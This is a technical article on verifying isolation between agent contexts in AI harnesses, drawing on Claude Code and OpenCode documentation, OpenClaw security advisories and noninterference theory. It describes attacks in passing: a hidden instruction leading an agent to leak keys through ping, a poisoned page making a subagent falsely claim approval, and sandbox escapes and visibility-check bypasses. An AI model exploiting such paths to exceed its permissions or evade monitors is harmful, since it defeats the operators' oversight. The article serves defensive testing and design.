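# Verifying isolation between contexts in an AI agent harness

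## What isolation between agent contexts means

A language model by itself only produces text. To read files, run commands or send messages, it needs an agent harness (also called scaffolding), which is the program that builds its prompts, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. One harness often serves several agent conversations at once, such as when a developer keeps two coding sessions open, a company's assistant answers hundreds of employees, or one session hands parts of its work to helper agents. Each separately running conversation with its own state is a context. Isolation between contexts means that activity in one does not affect the others, except where the design allows it.

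### One turn through a harness

Suppose a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" into a coding agent, a request that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, traces in its developer documentation. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls everything between that message and the moment the harness gives control back a turn. A turn consists of steps, each of them one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow. (Anthropic uses "turn" for the smaller unit, which can confuse anyone reading both.)

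The harness assembles the prompt for each model request. According to *The agent loop*, GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, every request includes the system prompt, the user's message and all earlier tool calls and results. Text from another context can therefore reach the model only if the harness puts it into the prompt.

The model answers with a tool call, in this case a structured request to run `npm test`, the command that runs a JavaScript project's tests. Nothing has happened yet. In Joshi's phrase the reply is "a request, not a decision", and the decision belongs to the permission layer. Anthropic documents the order of checks in its own harness, Claude Code:

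1. Hooks, which are scripts the developer has installed, may refuse the call or pass it on.
2. A matching deny rule blocks the call, even if a hook returned "allow" and even in the mode that skips permission prompts.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call out for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a session-wide setting for how much runs without asking, may approve the call.
5. A matching allow rule approves it.
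6. Whatever remains goes to a callback, typically one that asks a person.

If the harness does ask, the developer sees an approval request. For `npm test`, Claude Code shows a dialog whose options include approving the command once, approving it and not being asked again about commands that start with `npm test`, and refusing. A one-time approval covers only that request. The harness has to store a lasting approval in its approval state, which is its record of which actions a person has allowed, for which context and for how long.

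The harness then runs the command, stores the output (three failures, in Anthropic's example) and includes it in the next prompt. The loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The agent harness OpenClaw follows a similar process, from intake to saving the result, and allows only one run at a time per session. That rule keeps events within a session in order but does not by itself coordinate two sessions that write to the same file.

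### Contexts and where their state lives

A context may be a session, one user's chat on a shared service, a subagent (a helper agent that another agent started), or a scheduled run, where nobody is there to answer an approval request. Isolation has to hold over time as well as between simultaneous conversations. Joshi proposes counting a turn as watched only if a message that started it carries the person's mark. Otherwise, an automatic message that arrives hours after the person has left could run with that person's authority.

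An approval can outlast the context in which it was given. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the harness saves a rule at the root of the project's git repository. The rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository, including those in worktrees, which are extra working copies of the same project. An approval to modify files ends with the session. Two agents in separate worktrees therefore share saved command approvals even though their file edits are kept apart. A reviewer who sees an approval take effect in a second session needs to know which kind it was before calling it a bug.

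Tool permissions are the rules for which tools a context may call and with what arguments. In Claude Code, they come from settings files, the subagent's definition and the permission mode. Anthropic states that the harness enforces them, not the model, so instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code allows.

Memory is stored text or data that the harness can bring back in a later turn or session. A Claude Code subagent can have its own memory folder, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes three scopes for it. A folder with `user` scope is used across all of a person's projects. A folder with `project` or `local` scope belongs to one project, and only the `project` folder is meant to be shared with teammates through version control. The harness copies the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the folder's main file, whichever comes first, into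 the subagent's system prompt. Under `user` scope, a note that a subagent wrote while working on one client's code can therefore appear in its prompt when it works on another client's code, which the documentation permits.

### A documented example: subagents in Claude Code

Subagents are a good test of what isolation means in practice, because a subagent is useless unless it can receive a task and return a result. Anthropic describes each one as having its own context window and "independent permissions", but under the detailed rules as of late November 2026, those permissions are only partly independent.

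| State | Documented rule | Who can affect whom |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | An ordinary subagent starts without it; a fork, which copies the conversation so far, starts with all of it | Parent affects fork |
| Tools | An ordinary subagent inherits the main conversation's tools, less those that two filters remove; a fork gets its parent's exact set | Parent affects subagent |
| Permission mode | Several modes of the main conversation override the subagent's own setting | Parent affects subagent |
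| Lasting approval given at a background subagent's prompt | Claude Code applies it to the whole session | Subagent's request affects main conversation |
| Messages between agents | They can direct work, but they never count as the user's approval and cannot change permission settings | No effect on approvals or settings |
| Final report | It returns to the parent under a header that marks it as subagent output | Subagent affects parent |
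| Memory folder | It survives across conversations | Earlier run affects later run |

A subagent's definition can set its permission mode, and Anthropic says the setting takes effect when the main conversation is in the ordinary asking mode or in the mode that denies whatever would prompt. Even then, the definition cannot select the mode that skips permission prompts. If the main conversation already skips prompts, accepts file edits automatically or leaves approvals to a classifier, Claude Code ignores the definition's setting and runs the subagent in the main conversation's mode. For example, a reviewer subagent that is supposed to ask before each edit will edit without asking in a session that accepts edits automatically, unless its definition also withholds the editing tools. Subagents also inherit plan mode, which is for read-only exploration, because Anthropic says handing work to a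 subagent should not be a way around reviewing the plan.

Approving a subagent's request can also give the main agent permission. A background subagent works while the user continues in the main conversation, and its permission prompts appear there with its name on them. Anthropic says that if the user gives an answer that lasts beyond the one call, it applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. A user who means to let only one subagent edit files may therefore let the main agent edit them too. In Claude Code this is a permitted flow, meaning an influence between contexts that the policy allows, but it would be a serious defect in a harness that promised separate approvals for each subagent. A claim of isolation therefore can't be checked until someone has written down which flows are permitted.

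### Why access control is not enough

Most of the rules above are access control. They restrict who can read a file or call a tool, but not where the result goes next. Suppose an assistant serves two employees, Ana and Ben. Ana's context is allowed to read her salary letter and write to the assistant's memory, which Ben's context is allowed to read. If Ana's context saves her salary to memory, Ben's agent can quote it even though every access check passed.

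*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the gap in similar terms.

This 2026 paper, by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and two other organisations, observes that a sandbox controls only whether an agent gets access to information. In one attack it analyses, Claude Code let the network command `ping` run without approval, and an instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookups that `ping` makes. Separate rules for files and commands could not express the necessary restriction, which was that data from a particular file must not leave through a particular command.

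Information-flow control (IFC) attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data, and anything computed from it, may go. A label records whose data influenced a value or how far the value is trusted. For contexts, the simplest label is a set of names, such as {Ana} for text that Ana typed and {Ben} for Ben's notes.

Labels have an order, written ⊑, and data may move only to the same label or a higher one. With sets of names, L₁ ⊑ L₂ holds when every name in L₁ is also in L₂. So {Ana} ⊑ {Ana, Ben}, but {Ana} and {Ben} are unordered, and data may not pass between them in either direction. When a program computes a value from two others labeled L₁ and L₂, the result gets the lowest label at or above both, written L₁ ⊔ L₂. For sets, this is the union. A summary of Ana's letter and Ben's notes is therefore labeled {Ana, Ben}, and a harness that follows the labels will not show it in Ben's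 context, which is labeled {Ben}.

These labels protect confidentiality, which concerns where data may go. Integrity concerns what may influence a value, and it uses the same mechanism with labels such as *trusted* and *untrusted*. Here *trusted* is the lower label. Trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not go where the policy requires trusted data, and any mixture is untrusted. A subagent's report on a web page is untrusted, so it must not influence any entry written to the approval store.

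Approvals involve both integrity and confidentiality. If Ana's click on "always allow" lets a command run in Ben's context without a prompt, Ana has changed what Ben's agent may do, which is an integrity failure. Ben can also infer from the missing prompt that somebody approved the command, which is a small confidentiality leak. A search for copied strings would have missed both problems, because the influence passed through a yes-or-no decision inside the harness and no text moved between the contexts.

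Language models make labelling harder because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, they mix all their inputs, so nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt produced which part of a reply. The cautious approach is to give the reply the combined label of everything in the prompt.

The property that labels are meant to secure is noninterference: changing one context's inputs and actions never changes what another context observes.

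### What the harness does and what the model does

Verifying isolation means checking whether the harness lets one context affect another. Whether the model misuses text that it was legitimately shown is a separate question, though discussions of agent security often confuse the two.

Suppose a subagent reads a poisoned web page and reports to its parent that the user has already approved a deployment. The harness permits this report to reach the parent's model. If the model requests the deployment because of the false claim, the model has failed, but isolation of approval state has held if the harness then finds no approval on record and asks the user. Now suppose the model correctly requests a deployment its own user wants, but the harness looks up the approval under the wrong session and runs the command without asking. This is an isolation failure in the harness, and improving the model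 would not fix it.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, sort defences along similar lines. Model-level defences train the model to resist manipulation, system-level defences isolate and mediate what it can do, and user-level defences rely on approvals and audits. They stress that a model's good behaviour is probabilistic, so a monitor that refuses correctly 99% of the time still leaves an attacker the remaining 1%. The code that looks up an approval can be deterministic, which allows much stronger claims. These claims should hold whatever the model replies, including the worst reply an attacker could get from it.

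Even perfect isolation between contexts does not prevent text from misleading the model within one of them. It limits the damage to what that context could already do, plus whatever passes along the permitted flows. Claude Code scans subagent reports for text that imitates its own system messages, but Anthropic says the scan does not determine whether content is malicious. Joshi likewise concedes that marking outside text as data does not stop it from influencing a model.

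Five methods can check the harness's side of isolation, and they take very different amounts of effort. Example-based tests run hand-written scenarios, such as an approval in one session followed by the same command in another, and check the outcome. Property-based tests generate many sequences of actions and look for any that break a general rule, for instance by running the system twice with only one context's activity changed. Run-time labels travel with the data, so the harness can block a forbidden flow as it happens. With security types, programmers write the labels into the source code, and a compiler can reject a forbidden flow before the program runs. A formal proof establishes noninterference for every possible run of a mathematical model of the harness, or of the code itself.

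## Listing the ways one context can affect another

Each of these methods checks only the channels that someone thought to include. A test that two sessions keep separate approvals will pass even in a harness that sends one session's tool results to the other. The reviewer therefore starts by listing every piece of state that two contexts can both reach. For each piece, the reviewer records what writes it, what reads it and what key separates the contexts.

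A record's key is what the harness uses to look it up. Suppose Ana approves `npm test`. If the key for her approval is the command alone, the harness will find that approval when Ben's agent tries to run `npm test`, and the agent will run it without asking him. If the key also includes the session, the harness won't find an approval for Ben's session and will ask him for one.

It helps to start from storage rather than from features. The reviewer lists the database tables, files and long-lived objects in memory, then searches the code for every place that reads or writes them. For a typical harness the result looks something like this:

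| State | Who writes it | Who reads it | What should separate the contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval records | A person answering a prompt | The permission layer, before a tool call | Context, command, folder, environment and target machine |
| Permission rules | Settings files, parent agents, sometimes the model through a settings tool | The permission layer | The context or project that the rule covers |
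| Session lookups | The harness, when a session starts or changes | Status, history and messaging tools | Whether the calling session may see the target session |
| Subagent controls | Agents that redirect or stop others | The running subagent | Whether the target descends from the caller |
| Memory | Any context that saves a note | The prompt builder, in later runs | User, project and origin of the text |
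| Files | Any context with file access | Any context with file access | Separate folders or sandboxes |
| Tool servers | Every connected client | Every connected client | The connection each request came from |
| Caches | The first context to ask | Later contexts that make the same lookup | Context, plus everything the answer depends on |
| Queues | Everyone with a message waiting | The run that takes the next batch | The sender and that sender's authority |

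Timing and the model provider's own caches can also carry information, though they lie outside the harness's state.

Published faults are useful for checking such a list because each one involves a channel that developers missed. Most of the cases below come from OpenClaw, an open-source harness with an unusually long record of security advisories (public notices that describe a fault, the affected versions and the fix).

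### Keys that leave something out

OpenClaw's central process, the gateway, routes messages and can run commands on several paired machines, called nodes. Until version 2026.2.23, an approval for such a command did not record which node it was for, so one node could accept an approval that the operator had meant for another (GitHub Advisory Database, *OpenClaw: Node exec approvals could be replayed across nodes*, 2026, GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj). The fix stores the node's identifier with the approval and prevents the command from running on any other node.

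The key was still incomplete. A command also depends on its environment variables, which are settings it inherits from whatever started it, and OpenClaw could accept an old approval after those had changed. Version 2026.2.26 fixes this by tying each approval to the command and its arguments, the working folder, the agent and session, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the environment. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026) (GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2), OpenClaw now refuses the request if any of these is missing or different. The maintainers also deleted the older, looser matching code instead of keeping it as a fallback, and added regression tests for mismatches. GitHub rates the fault as low severity because few installations rely on these approvals. The two repairs suggest that a reviewer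 could go through each field of a request and ask whether changing it would change what the person thought they were approving.

Very similar approval buttons have different scopes in different harnesses. In the open-source coding agent OpenCode, an "always" approval lasts for the rest of the current session. A shell approval that takes effect in a second session would therefore be a fault in OpenCode, though it is normal behaviour in Claude Code.

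A key can also contain the right field in an unreliable form. OpenClaw accepts messages from chat services such as Telegram and Nextcloud Talk, and checks the sender against a list of allowed people. In many cases it compared usernames or display names, which people can change. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, count 13 advisories with this cause. The repairs they examine for Telegram and Nextcloud Talk match only the permanent account identifier. Telegram's old test suite checked that username matching worked, so that test passed while the flaw was present, and the fix had to reverse its expected result.

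The same mistake is easy to make in a cache, although none of these advisories concerns one. If a harness stores document search results under the search words alone, Ben can receive results that the harness retrieved with Ana's access rights.

### Authority from the wrong context

Even when the harness finds the right record, it may check the wrong party's authority. OpenClaw lets an agent redirect or stop the subagents it has started. Before version 2026.3.11, a subagent with no subagents of its own (a leaf subagent) could still use this control, and the harness judged its requests by its parent's scope. That scope covered all of the parent's subagents, so a leaf subagent confined to a sandbox (a restricted environment) could redirect a sibling with wider tool permissions. The code's only restriction on targets was that a subagent could not target itself. The fix removes the control from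 leaf subagents by default and limits every caller to its own descendants (GitHub Advisory Database, *OpenClaw: Leaf subagents could steer sibling sessions across sandbox boundaries*, 2026, GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff).

Before version 2026.3.1, a sandboxed OpenClaw session could also start an unsandboxed child by running it under a different agent whose configuration turned the sandbox off. OpenClaw now rejects the request if the caller is sandboxed and the child would not be (GitHub Advisory Database, *OpenClaw's sandboxed sessions_spawn now enforces sandbox inheritance for cross-agent spawns*, 2026, GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5).

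A message queue can give one person's message another person's authority, even without subagents. In its "collect" mode, OpenClaw gathers waiting messages and handles them as a batch. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw: Collect-mode queue batches could reuse the last sender authorization context* (2026) reports that when a batch contained messages from different people, the whole batch ran with the last sender's authority, including earlier messages from people with fewer rights. OpenClaw now splits a batch by the senders' authority before running it.

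Taking settings from a parent can be legitimate, and Claude Code does it deliberately with permission modes. In all three OpenClaw faults, the problem was that a request gained more authority than the context or person behind it had. A reviewer can look for this by identifying whose permissions the code reads at every check.

Text can also gain authority when it passes from one context to another. One OpenClaw session can send a prompt to another, and model providers expect a conversation to alternate between user and assistant. OpenClaw therefore stored the incoming prompt as a user message, with nothing to show that another agent had sent it. The GitHub Advisory Database describes this fault in *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026). Suwansathit and colleagues report that the memory-building code also received the prompt as an ordinary user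 instruction, so another agent's words could later reappear as the user's own history.

The repair labels each message as coming from an outside user, another session or the system itself. The harness then adds a short note to messages from other sessions when it rebuilds the prompt, and leaves those messages out when it builds memory. Leaving them out of memory works regardless of what the model does, but the note helps only if the model takes it into account.

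### Shared objects

Some leaks involve no approval or permission. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting to tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools. In versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of MCP's official TypeScript library, a server could send one client's results to another. The GitHub Advisory Database's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (2026) divides this fault, CVE-2026-25536, into two issues.

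The first concerns the transport, the object that carries messages between the server and its clients. Suppose a server uses a single transport for both Ana and Ben:

1. Ana's client sends its first request, number 0. The transport records that the answer to request 0 belongs on Ana's connection.
2. Ben's client also starts counting at 0. It sends its own request 0 before Ana's answer is ready, and the transport replaces Ana's connection with Ben's in its record.
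3. The tool finishes Ana's job. The transport looks up request 0 and sends her result to Ben.

This can happen whenever two clients using the library's ordinary numbering are active at the same time, even if nobody does anything hostile.

The second fault arises when separate transports share one server object. The object keeps a reference only to the transport that connected most recently, so a progress update or a question for Ana's user may go to Ben's client. Creating a new server and transport for each request avoids both faults, while creating a new transport but sharing the server avoids only the first.

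Version 1.26.0 raises an error when code tries to connect a server object that is already connected, or to reuse a transport that should serve one request. Code that used to leak silently now crashes, but sharing is still unsafe, so the server's developer has to create separate objects. The fault never appears with a single client, so a developer who tests alone on a laptop can't find it.

The inventory also has to include libraries. According to GitLab's *mcp-handler has a tool response leak across concurrent client sessions* (2026), versions of the mcp-handler package before 1.1.0 accepted vulnerable versions of the MCP library. The flaw was not in mcp-handler's own code, but applications that used it with a vulnerable version of the library could leak tool responses between concurrent client sessions.

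### A second path around the check

A correct fix can still leave other routes to the data open. OpenClaw's `session_status` tool, which reports on a session and can change its settings, needed three fixes in about a month.

OpenClaw's `session_status` tool originally accepted another session's key without checking whether the caller was allowed to see that session. A sandboxed subagent could therefore read data belonging to its parent or a sibling, and could change which model that session would use. *OpenClaw: session_status let sandboxed subagents access parent or sibling session state* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes this fault, CVE-2026-32918. Version 2026.3.11 added a visibility check before any reading or writing.

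But a caller can name a session in two ways, by its key or by a separate session ID. The new code made its check early and converted the ID into a key afterwards, so a session that the tool blocked under one name remained reachable under the other. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw: session_status sessionId resolution bypasses sandboxed session-tree visibility* (2026) gives the repair, which is to check after the conversion. (The CVE Program's *Session Isolation Bypass via sessionId Resolution* (2026) has the order the other way round, with the conversion first. That can't be right, since it would make the faulty code the same as the repaired code.)

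Both repairs concerned sandboxed callers. In April, GitLab's *OpenClaw: session_status still bypasses configured tools.sessions.visibility for unsandboxed invocations* (2026) reported that the tool still ignored the operator's visibility setting for callers outside a sandbox.

The rule against starting an unsandboxed child has a similar history. OpenClaw at first enforced it for ordinary subagents but not for children that run on the host machine through a component called ACP. Endor Labs identifies this difference as the root cause. Version 2026.3.2 blocked sandboxed sessions from starting ACP children through the session tool. But the `/acp spawn` command started them through separate code, which GitLab's *OpenClaw: Sandboxed /acp spawn requests could initialize host ACP sessions* (2026) reports had no guard until version 2026.3.7.

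Sometimes an unchecked path appears later, as the software grows. OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing the gateway's settings and used a manually maintained list to protect the sensitive ones. Developers added new settings without updating the list, and the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* lists command execution and memory indexing among the unprotected areas. A list of permitted settings would have been safer, because forgetting an entry would have blocked a harmless change.

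The inventory therefore needs to list each piece of state and every route to it, including alternative identifiers, chat commands, other runtimes and callers that the check's author didn't anticipate.

### A study of 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University wanted to know whether OpenClaw's faults had common causes. They collected all 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026, which arrived in three waves of 73, 150 and 247. They sorted the advisories by the component where the unsafe operation occurred, mapped the components to stages of an attack, and compared the code before and after selected repairs.

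| Component | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connection | Authenticates callers and routes their requests | 121 |
| Channel input | Receives messages from 15 chat platforms | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Passes the model's tool calls to the code that runs them | 69 |
| Container boundary | Confines tools to a sandbox | 39 |
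| Plugins and skills | Loads third-party extensions | 28 |
| Context window | Holds everything the model reads | 11 |
| Host operating system | Provides the shell, files and network | 3 |
| Model provider interface | Exchanges prompts and replies with the model | 2 |
| Inter-agent communication | Carries messages between agents | 1 |

The categories are based on where the unsafe code was, so a subagent that reads its parent's data through a tool may count under tool dispatch. More faults crossed between contexts than the one in the last row, since the sibling-control, session-status and child-sandbox faults alone include more than one case within the study's dates. The counts don't measure how dangerous each component is, because they also depend on where researchers looked. Much of the detailed analysis uses an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories. For instance, it discusses 35 channel advisories,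 while the final corpus had 119.

The study's main finding is that OpenClaw's dominant pattern was "per-layer, per-call-site trust enforcement", meaning that each place in the code that invoked an operation made its own decision about whom to trust. The chat adapters are the clearest case. Their developers worked separately on 15 platforms, and many of them used the changeable name instead of the permanent identifier to identify senders. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying a sender would have prevented all 13 of those advisories.

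They recommend going further, with a single policy check on requests as they pass between components. Each request would carry a record of who started it: an operator, an agent or another session. They did not build or test this, so the evidence for it is their reading of past repairs. One of those repairs also suggests that a shared check helps only if callers cannot reach the data without it. Corgea's *OpenClaw: session_status still bypasses configured tools.sessions.visibility for unsandboxed invocations* reproduces the maintainers' assessment of the April fault, that `session_status` had skipped "the shared visibility guard".

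### Permitted flows that disappear

Contexts can also be too separate. A harness that shared nothing between contexts would pass every leak test, but its subagents couldn't use the permissions they need.

A bug in OpenCode made a subagent ask the user again for permission to read a folder outside the project, when it should have inherited that permission from its parent session. The contributor remorses (2026) traced the cause in *fix(session): merge per-call tool rules into session permission*. OpenCode created the subagent's session with the right permissions, then sent its first prompt along with two rules that stop a subagent from delegating further work or editing the to-do list. Saving those two rules replaced the session's whole rule set, including the inherited permission.

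The fix appends the new rules to the existing set. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so the two prohibitions still work and the folder permission survives. Remorses also wrote a test that starts a subagent through the real task tool and checks that the child has its parent's permission. The test failed on the old code and passed on the new. The maintainers merged the change on June 8, 2026. By June 10 the project had another fix, titled "avoid sticky prompt tool overrides", which suggests that rules meant for one prompt may then have started to persist beyond it.

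A related patch risks passing too many permissions to subagents. OpenCode's subagents could see MCP tools but not run them, because the code that prepared a subagent's permissions never copied the parent's allow rules for those tools. *fix(opencode): inherit MCP tool allow permissions in subagent sessions* (ollikurki, 2026) proposes copying every allow rule whose name contains an underscore, since MCP tool names do. This would also copy any allow rule for `doom_loop`, a built-in OpenCode permission. Permitted flows therefore need to be described as exactly as forbidden ones.

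### When a leak counts as a fault

Whether any row of the inventory is a security problem depends on what isolation the harness is meant to guarantee. OpenClaw's guarantee is narrower than its session features might suggest. Its *Security trust model* defines one gateway as one trust boundary, for a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. A session key is "a routing selector, not an authorization token", so it determines where the gateway sends a message but doesn't establish who may read the session. The maintainers describe approvals as guardrails for the operator's intentions and say that users who may be hostile to one another need separate gateways.

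Because of this position, they close a report without action if it treats a session key as a login, or if it objects only that agents on one gateway can see each other's sessions. They do accept reports of faults that cross a boundary they have promised, such as a sandbox. They therefore fixed a fault that let a sandboxed subagent read its parent's state, even though an unsandboxed agent may read the same state by default. A sandboxed session can by default reach only the sessions it has started, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcript.

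Severity ratings vary with the answer to the same question. NVD's *CVE-2026-32918* (2026) lists a score of 9.2 out of 10, "critical", from the security firm VulnCheck for the first `session_status` fault. The maintainers rated unsandboxed callers' ability to bypass the visibility setting as medium in severity and narrow in scope, because the bypass stayed within the same agent.

The documented isolation can also change between versions. In February 2026 the maintainers responded to a report about transcripts leaking between users by adding the visibility setting. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) gives its default as `tree`, which limited a session to itself and the sessions it had started. By September the documented default was `all`, so an unsandboxed agent with tools could list, read and search every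 session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. A reviewer who found one agent reading another's transcript could have reported a fault under the February default, but by September the same behaviour matched the documentation. Agents with the message tool can also send messages across conversations by default, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

The inventory therefore needs two more columns, one for the version and settings under review and one for whether the design permits the flow. If Ana and Ben share an OpenClaw gateway with its current defaults, the entry for Ben's unsandboxed agent reading Ana's transcript is "permitted". Restricting session visibility will narrow what the agents can reach, but OpenClaw's advice for people who don't trust each other is to use separate gateways.

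## Stating the isolation claim precisely

An inventory lists where contexts might affect each other, but testing or proving isolation requires a specific statement about the harness that is either true or false. A store with two contexts and two commands is enough to show how to write such a statement.

### The example approval store

The example store serves contexts A and B, whose agents may want to run commands x and y. It has two operations:

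- `approve(c, x)` records that a person approved command x for context c.
- `run(c, x)` is the check that the harness makes before it runs x for context c. It returns "allow" if the store holds an approval and "ask" if a person has to decide first.

Approvals never expire and nobody can withdraw one. In Python, the whole store takes a few lines:

```python
class ApprovalStore:
    def __init__(self, key):
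        self.key = key
        self.approved = set()

    def approve(self, context, command):
        self.approved.add(self.key(context, command))

    def run(self, context, command):
        found = self.key(context, command) in self.approved
        return "allow" if found else "ask"

faulty   = ApprovalStore(lambda context, command: command)
repaired = ApprovalStore(lambda context, command: (context, command))
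```

The two versions of the store differ only in their keys. The faulty version uses the command alone as the key, while the repaired version uses the context and command together.

### Deleting one context's operations

The usual starting point is the definition of noninterference that Goguen and Meseguer proposed for operating systems and databases in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They model a system as a state machine with a starting state, a function that determines how each user's command changes the state, and a function that determines what each user sees. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves what the second group sees unchanged.

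For the store, let w be a sequence of operations, purge_A(w) the same sequence without A's operations, and obs_B(w) the list of answers that B receives. Then A does not interfere with B if

obs_B(w) = obs_B(purge_A(w)) for every sequence w.

Goguen and Meseguer compare what B sees at the end of the sequence. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, compares the answer to a single operation, which suits the store better, and notes that comparing all of B's answers is equivalent.

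Take the sequence `approve(A, x)`, `run(B, x)`:

| Store | B's answer | B's answer once A's step is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | allow | ask |
| Repaired | ask | ask |

One counterexample refutes the claim for the faulty store. Proving it for the repaired store takes a general argument rather than one successful example. The answer to `run(B, x)` depends only on whether the pair (B, x) is in the set. Only `approve(B, x)` can add that pair, and deleting A's operations leaves B's approvals in place, so the answer does not change. A real harness has many more operations, but unwinding conditions, which are checks on single steps, make the same kind of argument manageable.

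The claim so far covers interference in one direction. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated only if it does not interfere with anyone outside it and no one outside interferes with it.

If obs_B contains only the store's answers, the claim does not cover a settings page that shows B every saved approval. The reviewer therefore has to use the inventory to fill in obs_B with prompts, tool results, error messages and anything else that reaches B. The definition does not depend on how the harness separates contexts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), one of several works that borrow from process isolation, proposes that the runtime keep a separate session cache and tool workspace for each user. A harness could do that and still fail the definition because of a shared approval store.

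Noninterference doesn't guarantee that approvals work. A store that returns "allow" to every request satisfies it, as does one that always returns "ask", because A's operations never change the response. The claim therefore needs a further requirement that `run(c, x)` returns "allow" exactly when someone has approved x for c.

The other omission is state that exists before the first operation. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists among the paper's implicit assumptions that the initial state holds no sensitive information. A harness that loads last week's approvals from disk breaks this assumption. Suppose it keys new approvals correctly but looks up saved ones by command alone. If A approved x last week, `run(B, x)` returns "allow" today. Deleting A's operations from today's sequence does not change that result, because A has not done anything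 yet today.

### Comparing two runs

A second form of the definition closes that gap and is easier to test. Run the system twice, with B doing the same things both times and A doing something different, and compare B's answers:

if purge_A(w) = purge_A(w′), then obs_B(w) = obs_B(w′).

For a deterministic store, the two-run form is equivalent to the deletion form. If deletion never changes B's answers, then w and w′ each give B the same answers as their common purged sequence, and so the same answers as each other. Conversely, setting w′ = purge_A(w) in the two-run form gives the deletion form. To cover saved approvals, the reviewer also lets the two runs start from files that differ only in A's entries.

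Papers on information flow often call B's side "low" and A's side "high", after security clearances. In those terms, two runs with the same low inputs must have the same low outputs.

The same equation gives A confidentiality and B integrity. B cannot find out whether A approved x, and A cannot change which commands B's agent runs without an approval prompt. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes confidentiality in this end-to-end way, as an attacker's inability to infer secret inputs from outputs. Goguen and Meseguer's examples also include integrity. If the commands that write or delete a file do not interfere with a user, nobody can use those commands to change what the user reads from the file.

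### Why one run is not enough

Suppose a reviewer has a log with two lines, `approve(A, x)` followed by `run(B, x)`, which returned "allow". The log is equally consistent with the faulty store and with a harness that allows x for everyone, in which A had no effect on B. The reviewer can distinguish the two only by running `run(B, x)` without A's approval.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general reason. A trace is the record of one run, and a trace property is a set of acceptable traces. A system satisfies the property if all its traces are in the set, so a checker can judge each trace separately. Access control is a trace property, since each operation in a run either had the necessary rights or didn't. Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call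 such requirements hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is a set of traces. The two-run form belongs to a class called 2-safety, in which a pair of finite runs is enough to prove a violation.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of a two-run requirement. Any single run agrees with itself, so it satisfies the requirement when taken alone, and the monitor must accept it. Better reasoning doesn't remove this limit. Nine language models approved a violating example almost without exception when they judged it one action at a time, but flagged it when they saw both runs together. The paper also surveys six agent guardrails, none of which compares runs.

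Assertions on a single run can still be useful. An assertion that every "allow" has a matching approval from the same context would catch the faulty store, because it adds information that isn't in the log. But it covers only the failure its author had in mind. Suppose the store holds at most 100 approvals and discards the oldest when full. A can approve 100 commands and so displace B's approval of y, and B's agent then has to ask again. A has changed B's answers, but the assertion doesn't fail, because every "allow" still has a matching approval.

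Requiring "allow" *exactly* when there is an approval for that context would catch this too. B's own history would then fully determine B's answers, so the requirement implies noninterference. It is practical for a store with two operations, but for a whole harness, someone would have to specify the correct value of everything each context can observe. Comparing two runs doesn't require that specification.

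### Permitted flows

A harness with subagents has to let some contexts affect others. Rushby writes the policy as a relation between domains, which here are contexts. The notation u ⇝ v means that u is allowed to affect v, and every context is allowed to affect itself. To check what v can observe, the reviewer deletes the operations of every context that is not allowed to affect v and compares the answers as before.

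Suppose the store also has a parent context P, with A and B as its children, and an operation `spawn(P, c)` that starts child c and copies P's current approvals to it. The obvious policy is P ⇝ A and P ⇝ B, with no relation between A and B. This forbids direct flow between the siblings, but it lets information flow from P to a child at any time, whereas the design copies approvals only at spawn. If the code instead looked up P's approvals each time a child ran a command, an approval that a person gave to P an hour after the spawn would reach the child, and the policy would permit it.

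A builder who promises a copy at spawn and nothing later needs to say that P may affect A only *through* the spawn operation. This means treating the spawn of A as a small domain of its own, with P ⇝ Spawn_A and Spawn_A ⇝ A, but not P ⇝ A. Consider the sequence

`approve(P, x)`, `spawn(P, A)`, `approve(P, y)`, `run(A, x)`, `run(A, y)`.

The design should return "allow" for x and "ask" for y. But the 1982 deletion rule removes both of P's approvals, because P may not affect A. After the deletion, `run(A, x)` returns "ask" instead of "allow", so a store that works as its designer intended fails the rule. Rushby identified this problem for every policy with an intermediary. "P may not affect A" rules out all influence, including influence along the approved route.

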